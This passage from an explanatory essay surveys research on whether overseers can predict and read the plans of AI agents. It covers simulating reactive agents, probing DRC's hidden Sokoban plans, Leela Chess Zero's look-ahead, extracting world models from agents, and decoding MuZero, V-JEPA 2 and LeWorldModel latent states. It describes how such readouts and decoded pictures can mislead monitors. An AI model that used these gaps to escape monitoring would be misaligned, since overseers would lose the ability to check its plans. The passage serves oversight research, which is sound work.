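Access to a plan makes a planner easier to predict, but an engineer can make a reactive agent at least as predictable by building a good world model and keeping it outside the agent. In this experiment, IMPALA and its separate model also trained faster, taking about a day on one graphics processor compared with a week for MuZero, although Thinker played best of the four agents.

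A simulated sequence of this kind doesn't explain the agent's choice, because the agent didn't use it to choose. The reactive warehouse robot would still turn left because of a score of 0.71. But an overseer who watched a simulation of its next five moves would see it drive into aisle A, and could press the stop button in time.

The comparison was not entirely even, because it compared plans that the planners had made in order to act with simulations made only for forecasting. The researchers did not simulate the planners in the same way because a planner has to plan at every simulated step. A five-step forecast would then need a model that can predict ten steps ahead, and they allowed every agent only five. An overseer could simulate a planner too, if the model is good enough.

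To simulate the agent's next actions, the overseer needs a working copy of its policy and a separate model of the environment that produces the same kind of input the agent normally receives. Producing that input is easy for a Sokoban board but much harder for a self-driving car, where the model would have to generate realistic camera images. Developers have begun to build such models for agents that work with text. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) presents a language model that simulates the environments of language-model agents. The model is meant to improve agents, but in principle an overseer could use a similar one to simulate what an agent is about to do.

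### When the world model is poor

Outside games, an accurate world model may be impossible to build. Chung and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with three kinds of trouble:

- They shrank the main part of the world model from 128 channels to 32. In an example of its predictions, the character pushed a box through a wall and the blue tile disappeared.
- They made the game ignore a random quarter of the agent's moves. The world model could predict only one outcome for each action, so the character gradually faded from the predicted images.
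- They displayed the character up to one step away from its true position. It then vanished from the predictions completely.

On the action task, prediction accuracy generally fell less for the planners, whose plans the predictor could read, than for the simulated agents. The researchers think this is because tree search mainly needs the predicted rewards and values to be right, so a plan can still work despite errors in the predicted images. A reactive policy given a distorted board unlike any in its training may take an action it would never take in the real game. On the tile task, plans did better in some cases and simulation in others.

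These results are weaker evidence than the main ones. The researchers trained only one agent of each type per condition, compared with three in the main experiment. They also measured how far accuracy fell from the original results, where simulation was already more accurate, so a smaller drop doesn't by itself mean that the plan predicts actions better. And a poor world model changes how a planner plays, but not how DRC and IMPALA play, because they don't use it.

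The mixed result on the tile matters to an overseer because a plan can correctly show the agent's next action but be wrong about the outcome. For example, if the planner with the small model plans to push the box through the wall, it might push the box towards the wall as planned, but the box will not go through.

### Finding a plan that nobody designed

Chung and colleagues left open why DRC's activations helped a little in predicting its actions. The activations might contain a plan, or they might only describe the board in a form the predictor could learn from more easily. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for a plan in a DRC agent they had trained for 250 million steps.

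The researchers first guessed that the network might represent a plan by recording, for every square of the board, the direction from which the character will next step onto it and the direction in which the character will next push a box off it. Either entry could also be "never", if no such step or push is coming.

DRC stores 32 numbers for each square in each of its three layers. To test the guess, Bush and colleagues trained *linear probes*, very simple classifiers. A probe multiplies each of the 32 numbers by a weight and adds up the results to get a score for each possible answer (up, down, left, right or never). With only 160 weights, a probe can hardly solve a Sokoban level itself, so if its answers are correct, the information was probably already in the network.

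When a probe of the second layer predicted that the character would push a box up from a square, it was right 91% of the time, and it found 92% of the squares where this happened. A similar probe given only the contents of the square found none of them, and one also given the neighbouring squares found only 31%.

The researchers then drew the probes' predictions on the board as arrows. These usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets, although often with a flaw such as a missing arrow. DRC does three rounds of computation before each action, so the researchers could redraw the arrows after every round and watch the plan develop. Several routes grew at once, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In some levels, an obvious route appeared first, and a longer one replaced it when the first turned out to be blocked. When the researchers made the character stand still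 for the first five steps, the arrows became more accurate as the network kept computing.

A probe can find information that a network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also changed the plan to see whether the agent's behaviour would follow. Each possible answer $k$ has its own list of weights, $w_k$. Adding that list to the network's 32 numbers for a square, $g$, pushes the network towards that answer:

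$$g' = g + w_k$$

The researchers built 200 levels in which the character could reach the boxes by a short or a long path. They added the weights for "never" to squares on the short path, and the weights for the appropriate direction to the first square of the long path. In another 200 levels, they did the same with routes for a box. The table shows how often the agent solved the level by the longer route, and how often it did so when they added random numbers of similar size instead.

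| Intervention | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character's path, probe weights | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Character's path, random numbers | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, probe weights | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random numbers | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The hidden plan is therefore at least partly faithful, because changing it changes what the agent does.

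However, the plan doesn't fully predict the agent's next few actions. Bush and colleagues also trained probes to read off each of the agent's next ten actions, but these did only slightly better than probes that saw the raw board. The arrows show where each of the four boxes will go, but usually not which box the character will push first. This may be why DRC's activations helped the predictor so little in the earlier experiment, where it had to name five actions in the right order.

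### What it takes to read a hidden plan

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found a more direct way to read DRC's plan. The network has 96 channels, 32 in each layer, and each channel holds one number per square. In 59 of them, the numbers represent planned movement. For example, a high value for a square in one channel means that a box on that square will move down. When the researchers erased what these 59 channels had stored from earlier steps, the share of levels the agent solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 reduced it by 10.5%.

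Taufeeque and colleagues also tried to force a different next action by changing the channels or by using probes. For the planned paths of boxes, changing the channels worked in 86.3% of cases and using a probe in 82.5%. For the character's own path, the figures were 53.2% and only 20.7%. They conclude that the probes had partly relied on channels that merely correlate with the plan. (Bush and colleagues had more success with probes for the character's path, but they changed several squares at once, in levels built for the purpose.) A readout can therefore predict an agent's behaviour well without showing what causes it.

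The researchers worked out much of how the network builds its plan by studying the connections between channels. Some connections extend a path one square at a time. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a path and erase it. If two paths compete for the same box, the stronger one suppresses the other.

Although the agent lost 0.1 points for every step in training, the strength of a path stored in the network doesn't reflect the path's length. The agent tends to take short routes because the two ends of a short route meet sooner. The researchers used this to make the agent take a longer route. Unlike the warehouse planner's table, DRC's hidden plan has no totals that an overseer could compare.

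All this took detailed work on a small network in a simple game, and 21 of the 96 channels still have no clear interpretation. AI may be able to do more of this work. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave a team of AI agents the Sokoban game and a trained agent, and asked whether the trained agent forms internal plans. The team had no internet access and did not see the findings of Bush and colleagues. Du and Chung divided those findings into 11 parts, and the team rediscovered 75.8% of them on average over three runs. It was better at finding information in the network than at showing that the information affects behaviour, and it missed that plans grow from both ends. Its weakness at showing effects on behaviour matters for oversight, because causal tests distinguish a faithful readout from one that only looks right.

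### A hidden plan can be overruled

Researchers have also found look-ahead in a much stronger network, the one used by the chess program Leela Chess Zero. Like AlphaZero, the program combines a neural network with tree search, but the network can also choose moves without search. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network on 22,500 puzzles with a single winning line. From the network's activations in the starting position, a simple probe identified the winning side's second move, after the opponent's reply, with 92% accuracy.

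They tested for causation by replacing the network's activations with ones from a slightly altered position. Doing this on the square where that second move would land had an average effect large enough to cut the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%. The network apparently used the later move to choose the earlier one.

Jenner and colleagues selected puzzles that Leela solves and a weaker network doesn't, so their results show that look-ahead exists but not how common it is. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found faint traces of moves up to the seventh in a line, counting both players' moves. The network also seems to consider alternative lines. But the look-ahead varied greatly with the type of position, so an overseer couldn't count on finding a readable plan before every move.

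Even when the network contains a plan, it may not follow it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move Leela's network would play if it stopped after each of its 15 layers. In thousands of puzzles, the winning move ranked first after a middle layer, but the final layers replaced it with another move. The winning moves were mostly checks and captures, and 87.3% of these puzzles involved a sacrifice. In 68.3% of cases, the network played a quiet move instead.

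The network still looked ahead in the puzzles it got wrong. A probe could identify the later winning move in these puzzles with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles the network solved. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the final layers favour safe play, which is sensible in most positions. When they adjusted the activations so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had been getting wrong.

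An overseer who had read the hidden plan in one of these puzzles would have expected a sacrifice, but the network played a quiet move. A strong policy prior can outweigh the results of a tree search in much the same way. An overseer can see that conflict in the search log, whereas researchers had to develop a special method to find it in Leela's network.

### Does every capable agent contain a world model?

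Probing has to start afresh with each network. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a result that applies to any agent that is competent enough, whatever is inside it. They show that someone can extract a world model from such an agent just by giving it goals and recording which actions it chooses. The theorem assumes the following:

- The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, and the agent can get from any state to any other.
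- What happens next depends only on the current state and action, and the probabilities never change.
- The agent sees the complete state, and it always chooses the same action if the goal and the history are the same.
- The agent accepts goals made up of several sub-goals in order, such as "reach the loading bay, then turn left", as well as goals that offer a choice between such sequences.
- For every goal with up to $n$ sub-goals in a row, the agent's chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance.

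If $P$ is the true probability that an action in one state leads to a particular next state, the estimate $\hat P$ extracted from the agent satisfies

$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The proof treats an agent's choice between two goals as a bet on which one it is more likely to achieve. Suppose the floor of an aisle is slippery, so that "forward" moves the warehouse robot only 90% of the time, and an engineer wants to estimate this number from the robot's behaviour. The engineer gives the robot a choice of two goals. One is to turn left and then succeed in at most 80 of 100 attempts to go forward, and the other is to turn right and then succeed in more than 80. A competent robot turns right, because more than 80 successes are much more likely. If the engineer raises the threshold to 95, the robot turns left. By trying every threshold, the engineer finds that the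 robot switches at around 90, and so estimates that "forward" works about 90% of the time.

A less competent robot may switch a little too early or too late, and the formula puts an upper bound on the resulting error. With $P = 0.9$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the estimate is within 0.14 of the truth if the robot can handle 11 sub-goals in a row, and within 0.045 if it can handle 101. An agent that pursues only immediate results needs no world model, and Richens and colleagues prove that nothing about these probabilities can be inferred from its choices.

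They also tested the method in a small artificial environment with 20 states and five actions. The agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the last assumption, but the method still recovered an accurate model as long as the agent did well on average.

Richens and colleagues hope that such extracted models will help people check whether plans are safe. Their result also weakens one argument for planners, because if every sufficiently general agent contains a world model, planners aren't special in having one. But they point out that the theorem shows only that the agent contains this information, not that it uses it to plan. The extracted model predicts what would follow each action, but not which action the agent will choose. To predict the choice, an overseer could run the agent inside the model, as Chung and colleagues did with a separately trained model.

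The theorem's assumptions exclude the games in this section. A Sokoban box in a corner can never come out, and a captured chess piece never returns to the board, so neither game lets an agent reach every state from every other. The number of questions is also a problem, because the engineer must repeat the series of bets for every combination of state, action and next state. The 20-state environment has 2,000 such combinations. An open eight-by-eight Sokoban board with four boxes has about 38 million states, before counting actions and next states.

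Several papers from 2026 relax the theorem's assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and don't see the complete state. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) assumes only that agents do well on average, an assumption that fits the 20-state experiment better.

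The two papers seem to disagree about hidden states. Nayebi argues that good performance doesn't guarantee a recoverable model when the agent can't see everything, because different hidden processes can lead to identical behaviour. Cifuentes obtains a positive result, but according to Nayebi it relies on fully observed goals. If the goals concern only what the agent can observe, Nayebi proves the weaker result that the agent's memory must distinguish situations that call for clearly different predictions.

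Nayebi adds that no theorem of this kind can guarantee that an agent represents distinctions its goals never test. In Sokoban, for example, DRC and IMPALA never had a goal that involved the blue tile, and their activations didn't help to predict whether they would step on it. An extracted model may therefore not include something an overseer worries about if the designers left it out of the agent's goals.

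Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, question whether real agents can be competent at every goal. They prove that if an agent is less than optimal and looks only at the current state and its goal, then for any failure rate below 100%, it will fail more often than that at some long enough goal. They propose certifying an agent's knowledge one step at a time, concentrating on the steps that matter most, such as logging in to a website. Their procedure uses similar bets to find a range for the probability that the step will work. It issues a certificate if the true probability lies in that range, so whoever runs the check must already know the true probability.

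## Can people see what a learned model predicts?

The planner in the Tug of War studies predicted the health of bases and the number of soldiers in each lane, so people who knew the game could dispute its predictions. Planners that learn from camera images or game screens usually predict a *latent state* instead, a learned list of numbers that represents a situation but has no built-in meaning for people. To read such a prediction, people need a *decoder*, a network trained to turn the list into an image or another readable form. This can fail if the latent state doesn't contain what the overseer wants to see, or if the decoder adds something that isn't in it.

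### What MuZero learns to predict

MuZero is the best-studied case. Its representation network $h$ turns the current board or screen into a latent state. Its dynamics network $g$ takes a latent state and an action, and outputs a reward and the next latent state. Its prediction network $f$ takes a latent state and outputs a policy prior and a value. One simulated line of play therefore looks like this:

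$$s^{0}=h(o_t),\qquad (r^{k},s^{k})=g(s^{k-1},a^{k}),\qquad (p^{k},v^{k})=f(s^{k})$$

Here $o_t$ is the real observation, and $s^k$ is the latent state after $k$ simulated actions. After $h$ processes the real screen, the search uses only latent states.

The training program takes a stretch of a recorded game, feeds the recorded actions to $g$ for $K$ steps (usually five), and compares the outputs with what happened. Apart from a small penalty on large weights, the loss is

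$$L=\sum_{k=0}^{K}\big[\ell^{p}(\pi_{t+k},p^{k})+\ell^{v}(z_{t+k},v^{k})\big]+\sum_{k=1}^{K}\ell^{r}(u_{t+k},r^{k})$$

Each $\ell$ measures the error in one prediction. The prior $p$ should match $\pi$, the share of visits each action received in the search MuZero ran at that point in the game. The value $v$ should match $z$. In board games, $z$ is the final result. In Atari games, it is the reward over the next few steps plus an estimate of the rest. The predicted reward $r$ should match $u$, the reward the agent received.

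No term in the training loss compares the latent state with the board. Keeping track of every stone reduces the loss only if it improves the predicted rewards, values or moves. Schrittwieser and colleagues present this freedom as a strength, because the agent can "invent, internally, the rules or dynamics" that lead to the most accurate planning. For an overseer, it means the model may leave out anything that doesn't affect those three predictions.

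### Two situations, one latent state

He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, connect this loss to the principle of *value equivalence*, which they credit to Grimm and colleagues. In its long-run form, a model is value equivalent for a set of policies if it gives the correct expected reward for each of them:

$$\hat V^{\pi}(s)=V^{\pi}(s)\quad\text{for every state } s \text{ and every policy } \pi \text{ in the set}$$

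Adding policies to the set makes the condition harder to meet. If it holds for every deterministic policy, planning with the model is guaranteed to find the best behaviour. But even then, the model may not distinguish between situations that an overseer would never confuse.

Suppose the warehouse robot has entered aisle B and something is blocking the way. It may be a pallet or a kneeling worker, and neither will move for now. The robot loses one point if it backs out to the junction, and four more on the rest of the trip from there. The designers have set a ten-point penalty for any collision, which also ends the trip.

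| In aisle B | Total if the robot backs out | Total if it drives on | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pallet | −5 | −10 | Back out |
| Kneeling worker | −5 | −10 | Back out |

The two rows are identical, so the model can use the same latent state for both, say (0.8, −1.3), and still predict every reward, value and move correctly.

Now suppose an engineer adds a decoder and trains it to minimise the squared error of each pixel. It receives the same two numbers in both situations, so it has to draw the same picture for both. The picture with the smallest average error is a blend, weighted by how often each situation occurs:

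$$d(s)=q\cdot\text{pallet image}+(1-q)\cdot\text{worker image}$$

If the blockage is a pallet 99 times out of 100, $q$ is 0.99, and the overseer sees a pallet with a faint smudge even when a person is in the aisle. The latent state no longer distinguishes a pallet from a person, so a better decoder would not help.

The designers could prevent this by penalizing a collision with a person more heavily than one with a pallet. The two situations would then have different values, and an accurate model would have to separate them. But this works only for dangers that the designers thought of when they wrote the reward. The loss also allows the model to merge situations without requiring it to, so experiments would have to show whether a trained network does.

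### Decoding MuZero

In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained MuZero with a decoder on 9×9 Go, Gomoku, and the Atari games Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong. They trained the decoder together with the rest of the program, adding its drawing errors to the loss, which pushed MuZero to keep visible details in its latent states. For the Atari games, they gave the drawing errors a weight of 25 and added another term that pulls predicted latent states towards those computed from the real screens. The decoder's pictures therefore show what MuZero can represent when trained this way, and an ordinary MuZero may keep less detail.

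The researchers first decoded latent states encoded directly from real positions into pictures. For positions like those the program had met late in training, the stones in the board games were accurate. The Atari pictures usually had the right outlines, but the ghosts in Ms. Pacman were blurry and the ball in Breakout was missing. The pictures were worse for situations from early in training, which the finished program rarely meets. Blurry stones appeared in the wrong places, and some of Breakout's bricks disappeared.

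They then decoded the states predicted one to 20 steps ahead. The boards stayed clear for the first few steps but were blurry by the twentieth. In the Atari games, the decoded images were worst for small moving objects, and errors grew quickly beyond five steps, the number used in training. In the board games, long simulations still followed the course of the real game fairly well.

The missing ball shows how hard it is to interpret a decoded picture. The Breakout agent's latent states probably contain information about the ball in some form, because the agent could hardly have averaged about 359 points otherwise. The ball covers only a few of the image's 9,216 pixels, so the decoder can leave it out with almost no increase in error. An overseer who took the picture literally would conclude that the agent had lost track of the most important object in the game.

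Adding the decoder changed the programs' playing strength only slightly in most games. The board-game figures are Elo ratings, with the decoder-free version set to 1,000, and the Atari figures are average scores.

| Game | With decoder | Without decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Go | 1,089 | 1,000 |
| Gomoku | 1,049 | 1,000 |
| Breakout | 359 | 383 |
| Ms. Pacman | 4,529 | 3,733 |
| Pong | 19.7 | 20.1 |

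A lead of 89 Elo points means winning about five games in eight, but this doesn't show that decoders make MuZero better at Go. When Guei and colleagues varied the weights of the extra terms, the Go ratings ranged from 919 to 1,131 with no clear pattern. The results suggest that developers can make this kind of planner more readable without making it play much worse, at least in small games.

They also decoded part of a Gomoku search tree. MuZero's search doesn't use the rules of the game below the root, so the tree contained impossible positions, such as one where a player had put a stone on an occupied point and another where White completed five in a row after Black had already won. The decoder drew the legal positions accurately but blurred the impossible ones. Blur could be a warning that a prediction is outside the model's experience, although one tree is too little evidence to rely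 on it.

### Playing well on predictions that look wrong

MuZero can make good choices despite bad pictures because its search uses the values, which can be right when the predicted scene is wrong. In the Gomoku tree, White's impossible five in a row did not change the prediction that Black had won. Guei and colleagues extended simulated games past their end and found that the values stayed accurate for about ten further steps.

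The search also averages many values, so errors can cancel out. Suppose a move is worth 0.6, and the four positions below it get estimates of 0.9, 0.3, 0.8 and 0.4. Every estimate is off by at least 0.2, but their average is exactly 0.6. In Go, Guei and colleagues found that averages over 15 or 30 simulated steps were much more accurate than single predictions. In Pong, averaging made no difference, but the errors stayed within a limited range and were mostly in the same direction. An error that raises every move's value by the same amount doesn't change which move ranks highest.

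They back this up with a short mathematical argument. If each estimate for move $i$ is the true value $\mu_i$ plus an error $\delta_{i,t}$, then the average after $n_i$ simulations is

$$\bar X_i=\mu_i+\frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{t=1}^{n_i}\delta_{i,t}$$

and the search will eventually find the best move if the last term shrinks to zero. The argument assumes that the errors cancel out. Errors that consistently favour one move won't, however many simulations the program runs. Playing strength in Go and Gomoku kept rising with more simulations, but in Breakout and Ms. Pacman it fell once the search reached thousands of them. Guei and colleagues suggest that accumulated errors in the values are to blame.

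This makes individual predictions a poor guide to the quality of a decision. A person who opened the branch with the estimate of 0.3 would think the program had badly misjudged the position, though that error had no effect on the average. A decoded state may also be clear and correct but have a wrong value, and the value determines the move. Anyone who displays decoded states should therefore display the values next to them.

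### Why not the other action?

Overseers often ask why an agent didn't do something else. Answering requires the agent's model to predict the result of an action the agent rejected. Jinke He and colleagues tested how good such predictions are. They trained 30 MuZero agents on each of two simple control tasks, Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a cart) and Lunar Lander, and 20 on Breakout.

For a sequence of $h$ actions from a real state, they compared the reward that the model predicted with the reward that the sequence would really bring:

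$$\text{error}=\Big|\sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^{k}r_{t+k}-\sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^{k}\hat r_{t+k}\Big|$$

When the agents followed their usual behaviour, the error was close to zero over short horizons and grew over longer ones, even within the number of steps used in training. So the models were not fully value equivalent even for the behaviour that produced their training data.

The researchers then ranked every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole, and of four in the other two tasks, by how likely the agent was to choose it. In all three tasks, the error was larger for less likely sequences. This pattern seemed to become clearer with more training, perhaps because the agents had settled into fixed habits and no longer generated data about alternatives.

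An answer to "why not the other action?" therefore depends on the model's least reliable predictions. If the warehouse robot rarely takes aisle B, its model was trained on few examples of what happens there. The predicted total of −6 for turning right may be badly wrong, while the −4 for turning left is probably close.

"The robot turned left because it predicted −6 for turning right" can be a faithful explanation even when the prediction is wrong, because a wrong prediction can still cause a choice. The overseer's mistake is to treat the prediction as information about aisle B. This matters most when the overseer has a better idea than the agent. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, He and colleagues used models from early in training to evaluate the same agents' later, more skilful behaviour, and the errors were large. When a person suggests a better action, the model may therefore predict a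 bad outcome only because the agent has never learned what that action leads to.

He and colleagues also tested how well the models could support a search that wasn't guided by the agent's policy. They gave every action the same prior and replaced the value network with random play inside the model. In Lunar Lander and Breakout, this search failed completely with the learned model, although it worked with the true one. With the normal policy prior, the search stayed closer to the agent's usual actions, where the model was more accurate. The prior therefore partly protects MuZero from its model's errors, but that protection is lost when an overseer asks about an unusual action.

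A display could warn people that a prediction may be unreliable by showing the prior probability of each action next to its predicted result. An overseer should put little trust in the prediction for an action the agent would choose only once in a thousand times. The study tested MuZero on three deterministic tasks, without a decoder or other extra training terms. He et al. suspect that models trained to reconstruct what they observe may generalise better when data is scarce, but they leave that for others to test.

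### Planners that compare lists of numbers

MuZero's latent states are hard to read because its training doesn't require it to produce images. Some researchers now recommend, as a general principle, that world models not generate images. In his Brown University slides, LeCun says world models should predict the results of actions "in abstract representation space", and should not be simulators, digital twins, generative models or video generators. He argues that a model that generates images has to predict every detail, including unpredictable ones, whereas an abstract model can ignore noise and irrelevant detail.

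LeCun's preferred design is the *joint embedding predictive architecture* (JEPA). An encoder turns each image into a latent state, and a predictor learns to output the latent state of the next image. The training loss is the distance between the predicted latent state and the one the encoder computes from the actual next image. A further measure prevents the encoder from giving every image the same latent state, which would make the loss trivially small.

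*V-JEPA 2* (2025) applies this to a robot arm. Its encoder first learned from a large collection of internet videos. The researchers then trained a predictor on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. A person tells the robot what to do by giving it a photograph of the finished result. The encoder turns each image into a 16-by-16 grid with 1,408 numbers in every cell, or 360,448 numbers in all. The planner looks for the actions that minimise

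$$E(a_{1:T})=\lVert P(a_{1:T};\,s_k,z_k)-z_g\rVert_1$$

where $P$ is the predicted grid after the actions, $z_k$ and $z_g$ are the grids for the current image and the goal photograph, and $s_k$ is the position of the arm. The double bars mean that the planner subtracts one grid from the other and adds up the sizes of all 360,448 differences. The robot carries out the first action and plans again.

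A person can look at the goal photograph and at the total $E$ for each candidate action. *V-JEPA 2* plots this total for a range of sideways movements in one reaching task. The plot has a smooth valley whose lowest point is in the right direction, but for a movement only about half as large as the correct one. The plot is readable, and it is faithful because the planner chooses actions by $E$. But it shows only how close the model predicts each action will bring the scene to the photograph. The overseer can't see from it whether the arm will knock over a glass on the way.

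Engineers could make the total slightly more informative by splitting it into its 256 cells and colouring the camera image accordingly. The overseer would then see roughly where the prediction differs from the goal, but not how. The location would be approximate because the encoder mixes information from different parts of the image.

The robot picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80% of trials, compared with 15% for Octo, a reactive policy that the researchers had trained further on the same recordings. The planner clearly works, but people can learn less from reading it than from the two-line warehouse table.

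*LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) goes further in the same direction, compressing an image of 150,528 numbers into 192. The planner tries 300 action sequences at a time, keeps the 30 predicted to end closest to the goal, samples new sequences around those, and repeats this 10 or 30 times. The resulting plan has five steps of five actions each, and the agent carries out all 25 actions before planning again. An overseer who can read the plan therefore has more time than usual to object to it.

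Maes and colleagues trained a decoder to turn their model's predictions into pictures. They trained it after they had finished the model, and they use it only for visualisation. In simulations of an arm moving a cube, the pictures preserved the layout of the scene and the movement of the cube, but lost the angle of the gripper over longer predictions.

The blurry gripper reflects a real gap in LeWorldModel's latent state, unlike the missing ball in Breakout, which the decoder probably caused. Maes and colleagues also trained probes to read particular quantities directly from the latent state. The probes' estimates had a correlation with the true value of 0.998 for the gripper's position but only 0.213 for its angle. In an older model that represents images with far more numbers, the correlation for the angle was 0.917.

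Latent planners can also warn people without producing a picture. When the next image arrives, the program can measure how far the image's latent state is from the predicted one. Maes and colleagues call this distance surprise. It rose sharply when they made objects jump to random places, but suddenly changing an object's colour had no statistically significant effect. That is sensible if colour doesn't matter to the task, but it would be a problem if, for example, a factory warning light turned red.

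The same problem could affect the safety terms in LeCun's design, which a program evaluates on predicted latent states. If the encoder has dropped the difference between a pallet and a person, the program cannot apply a rule against hitting people. The people who write such rules therefore need to know what the latent state contains, even if no overseer looks at a decoded plan.

Abstraction could also make plans easier to understand, but someone would still have to find out what a trained model's abstract steps mean. One of LeCun's slides shows a trip from his office to Paris, planned at several levels. The upper level has steps such as taking a taxi to the airport, and lower levels fill in the details. People would find the upper level far easier to follow than a list of muscle movements, but LeCun wrote the English labels himself. A trained hierarchy would produce lists of numbers at every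 level.

### Models that do predict images

V-JEPA 2 also reports planning with Cosmos, a video-generation model, after further training on the robot recordings. A person could watch the futures Cosmos predicted. Planning each action took four minutes with Cosmos and 16 seconds with the latent model, even though the latent model considered ten times as many candidates. The table shows how often the robot succeeded in one of the two laboratories, with ten trials per task.

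| Task | Cosmos | V-JEPA 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 80% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 0% | 60% |
| Grasp a box | 20% | 20% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 0% | 80% |
| Pick up and place a box | 0% | 50% |

A single comparison, run by one model's developers, doesn't settle which approach is better. They say nobody had reported using Cosmos to control a robot before, so others may get better results with it. But an overseer who wants video has to allow for this kind of delay. The researchers scored Cosmos's predictions as they did their own model's, by comparing them with the goal in the model's latent space, so the images didn't affect the decision and the video would have been a by-product.

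Dreamer already has a decoder, because its world model learns partly by reconstructing images. Wenninghoff used this decoder to build a prototype that shows a DreamerV3 agent's imagined future (*Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning through Introspective Explanations*, 2024). When a user asks about an action, the world model predicts the next state and the agent's policy picks an action for it. These two steps repeat until the program predicts that the agent has reached its goal. The imagined future is meant to show developers what the agent is trying to achieve and what it assumes about the world.

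The images measure only 64 by 64 pixels and are not sharp. A worse problem is that if the agent walks in a circle in its imagination, it may come back to a different place from the one it left. This would make the method unreliable for mazes and route planning. Wenninghoff planned studies with developers and ordinary users, but left other projects to investigate the risk that such explanations create false confidence.

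Wenninghoff and Schwammberger (2025) developed the method further in *Interpretable World Model Imaginations as Deep Reinforcement Learning Explanation*. They compare the agent's predictions with what happened at each step to find out whether a failure came from the world model, the value estimates or the predicted rewards. This is a good use of Dreamer's predictions because it works even though the agent doesn't use them to choose its actions.

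### Does the picture show what the planner used?

A decoder is itself a trained network, which creates what Liu (2026), in *Probing the Latent World*, calls the attribution problem: when a trained component turns latent states into something readable, nobody can tell how much of the output comes from the latent states and how much from the component. For instance, a camera above a warehouse always films the same walls. A decoder can store those walls in its weights and draw them perfectly even if the latent state contains nothing about them, and the picture looks convincing because most of it never changes.

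*Latent Goal Prediction from Language for Model-Based Planning* (2026) trained a decoder to draw images from the latent states of LeWorldModel, which had already been trained, and saved its drawing of the same test image at several points during the decoder's training. The drawings became more accurate because the decoder improved, while the latent state stayed the same. A person who saw only an early drawing would have underestimated what the model had encoded.

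Liu proposes to avoid trained image decoders and instead sort V-JEPA 2's latent states into eight symbols, without giving the sorting program any labels. This leaves less room for invention, but people learn very little from the symbols. The symbols differed between types of filmed action, but carried at most 0.117 bits of information about the type of action, out of a possible 3. They also have no meaning until someone works out which situations produce them.

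Even an accurate drawing of the present says little about the model's predictions. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, test for these separately. They require that different situations have different latent states, a condition that the pallet and the worker violate. They also require that the predicted latent state match the one the encoder computes after the action:

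$$\hat f(z_t,a_t)=z_{t+1}$$

They call a model that meets both conditions "faithful", meaning true to its environment. Whether an explanation is faithful to a decision is a separate question.

They tested DreamerV3, LeWorldModel and TD-MPC2 on three simple control tasks. None of the models solved its tasks by predicting the environment accurately. TD-MPC2 is a planner that combines a short search with a trained policy and value function. The table shows two versions of it that learned to swing up a pole on a cart. One received the exact physical state, and the other received a single image and the true velocities. A match of 100% means the predicted latent states were perfect.

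| Input | Error in velocity read from the latent state | Match after 10 steps | Match after 30 steps | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact state | 1.2% | 97.4% | 83.4% | 878 |
| Image and velocities | 1.8% | 79.5% | 5.0% | 865 |

The second agent did nearly as well as the first, and a probe could read the current velocities from its latent state almost perfectly. But the agent's predictions 30 steps ahead were almost unrelated to what happened. A video decoded from its predictions would start with the correct scene and gradually become wrong, and a viewer couldn't tell from the video where the errors began.

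The agent can tolerate this because it doesn't search 30 steps ahead. It searches to a short horizon and uses its value function to estimate everything beyond that, like the −2 in the warehouse table. When Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider removed the trained reward, value and policy networks and planned with the predicted states alone, the rewards of image-based agents fell sharply on two of the three tasks. The removed networks had been making up for faults in the predicted states, the only part of the model that people can draw. A faithful film of a plan would therefore stop at the planner's horizon and show the estimated value there.

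Accurate predictions don't guarantee a readable latent state either, because a model can mix several properties of the world together in that state. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (2026) proves that, for the training method LeWorldModel builds on, a linear readout can recover the world's underlying variables if and only if those variables follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve). A ball's speed might come close to that, but an overseer may care more about whether a door is open or shut, which does not.

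Researchers have begun to look inside these models more directly. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (2026) probes V-JEPA 2's encoder layer by layer to find where information about physics appears. *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (2026) changes such information while a video encoder runs. Both papers study networks that process video, so the next step would be to apply their methods to a planner as it chooses an action.

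In the warehouse, a researcher could take a decoded plan that shows a worker in aisle A, change the latent state until the worker disappears from the picture, and have the planner choose again from the changed state. If the robot now drives into the aisle, it had been staying out because of the part of the latent state that the decoder draws as a worker. If the robot's choice stays the same whenever the researcher repeats this, the decoder may be drawing the worker from information that the planner ignores. The researcher would also have to make random changes of the same size, as Bush and colleagues did in Sokoban, because almost any large enough change to the latent state can change a plan.

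## Why can a plan look better than it is?

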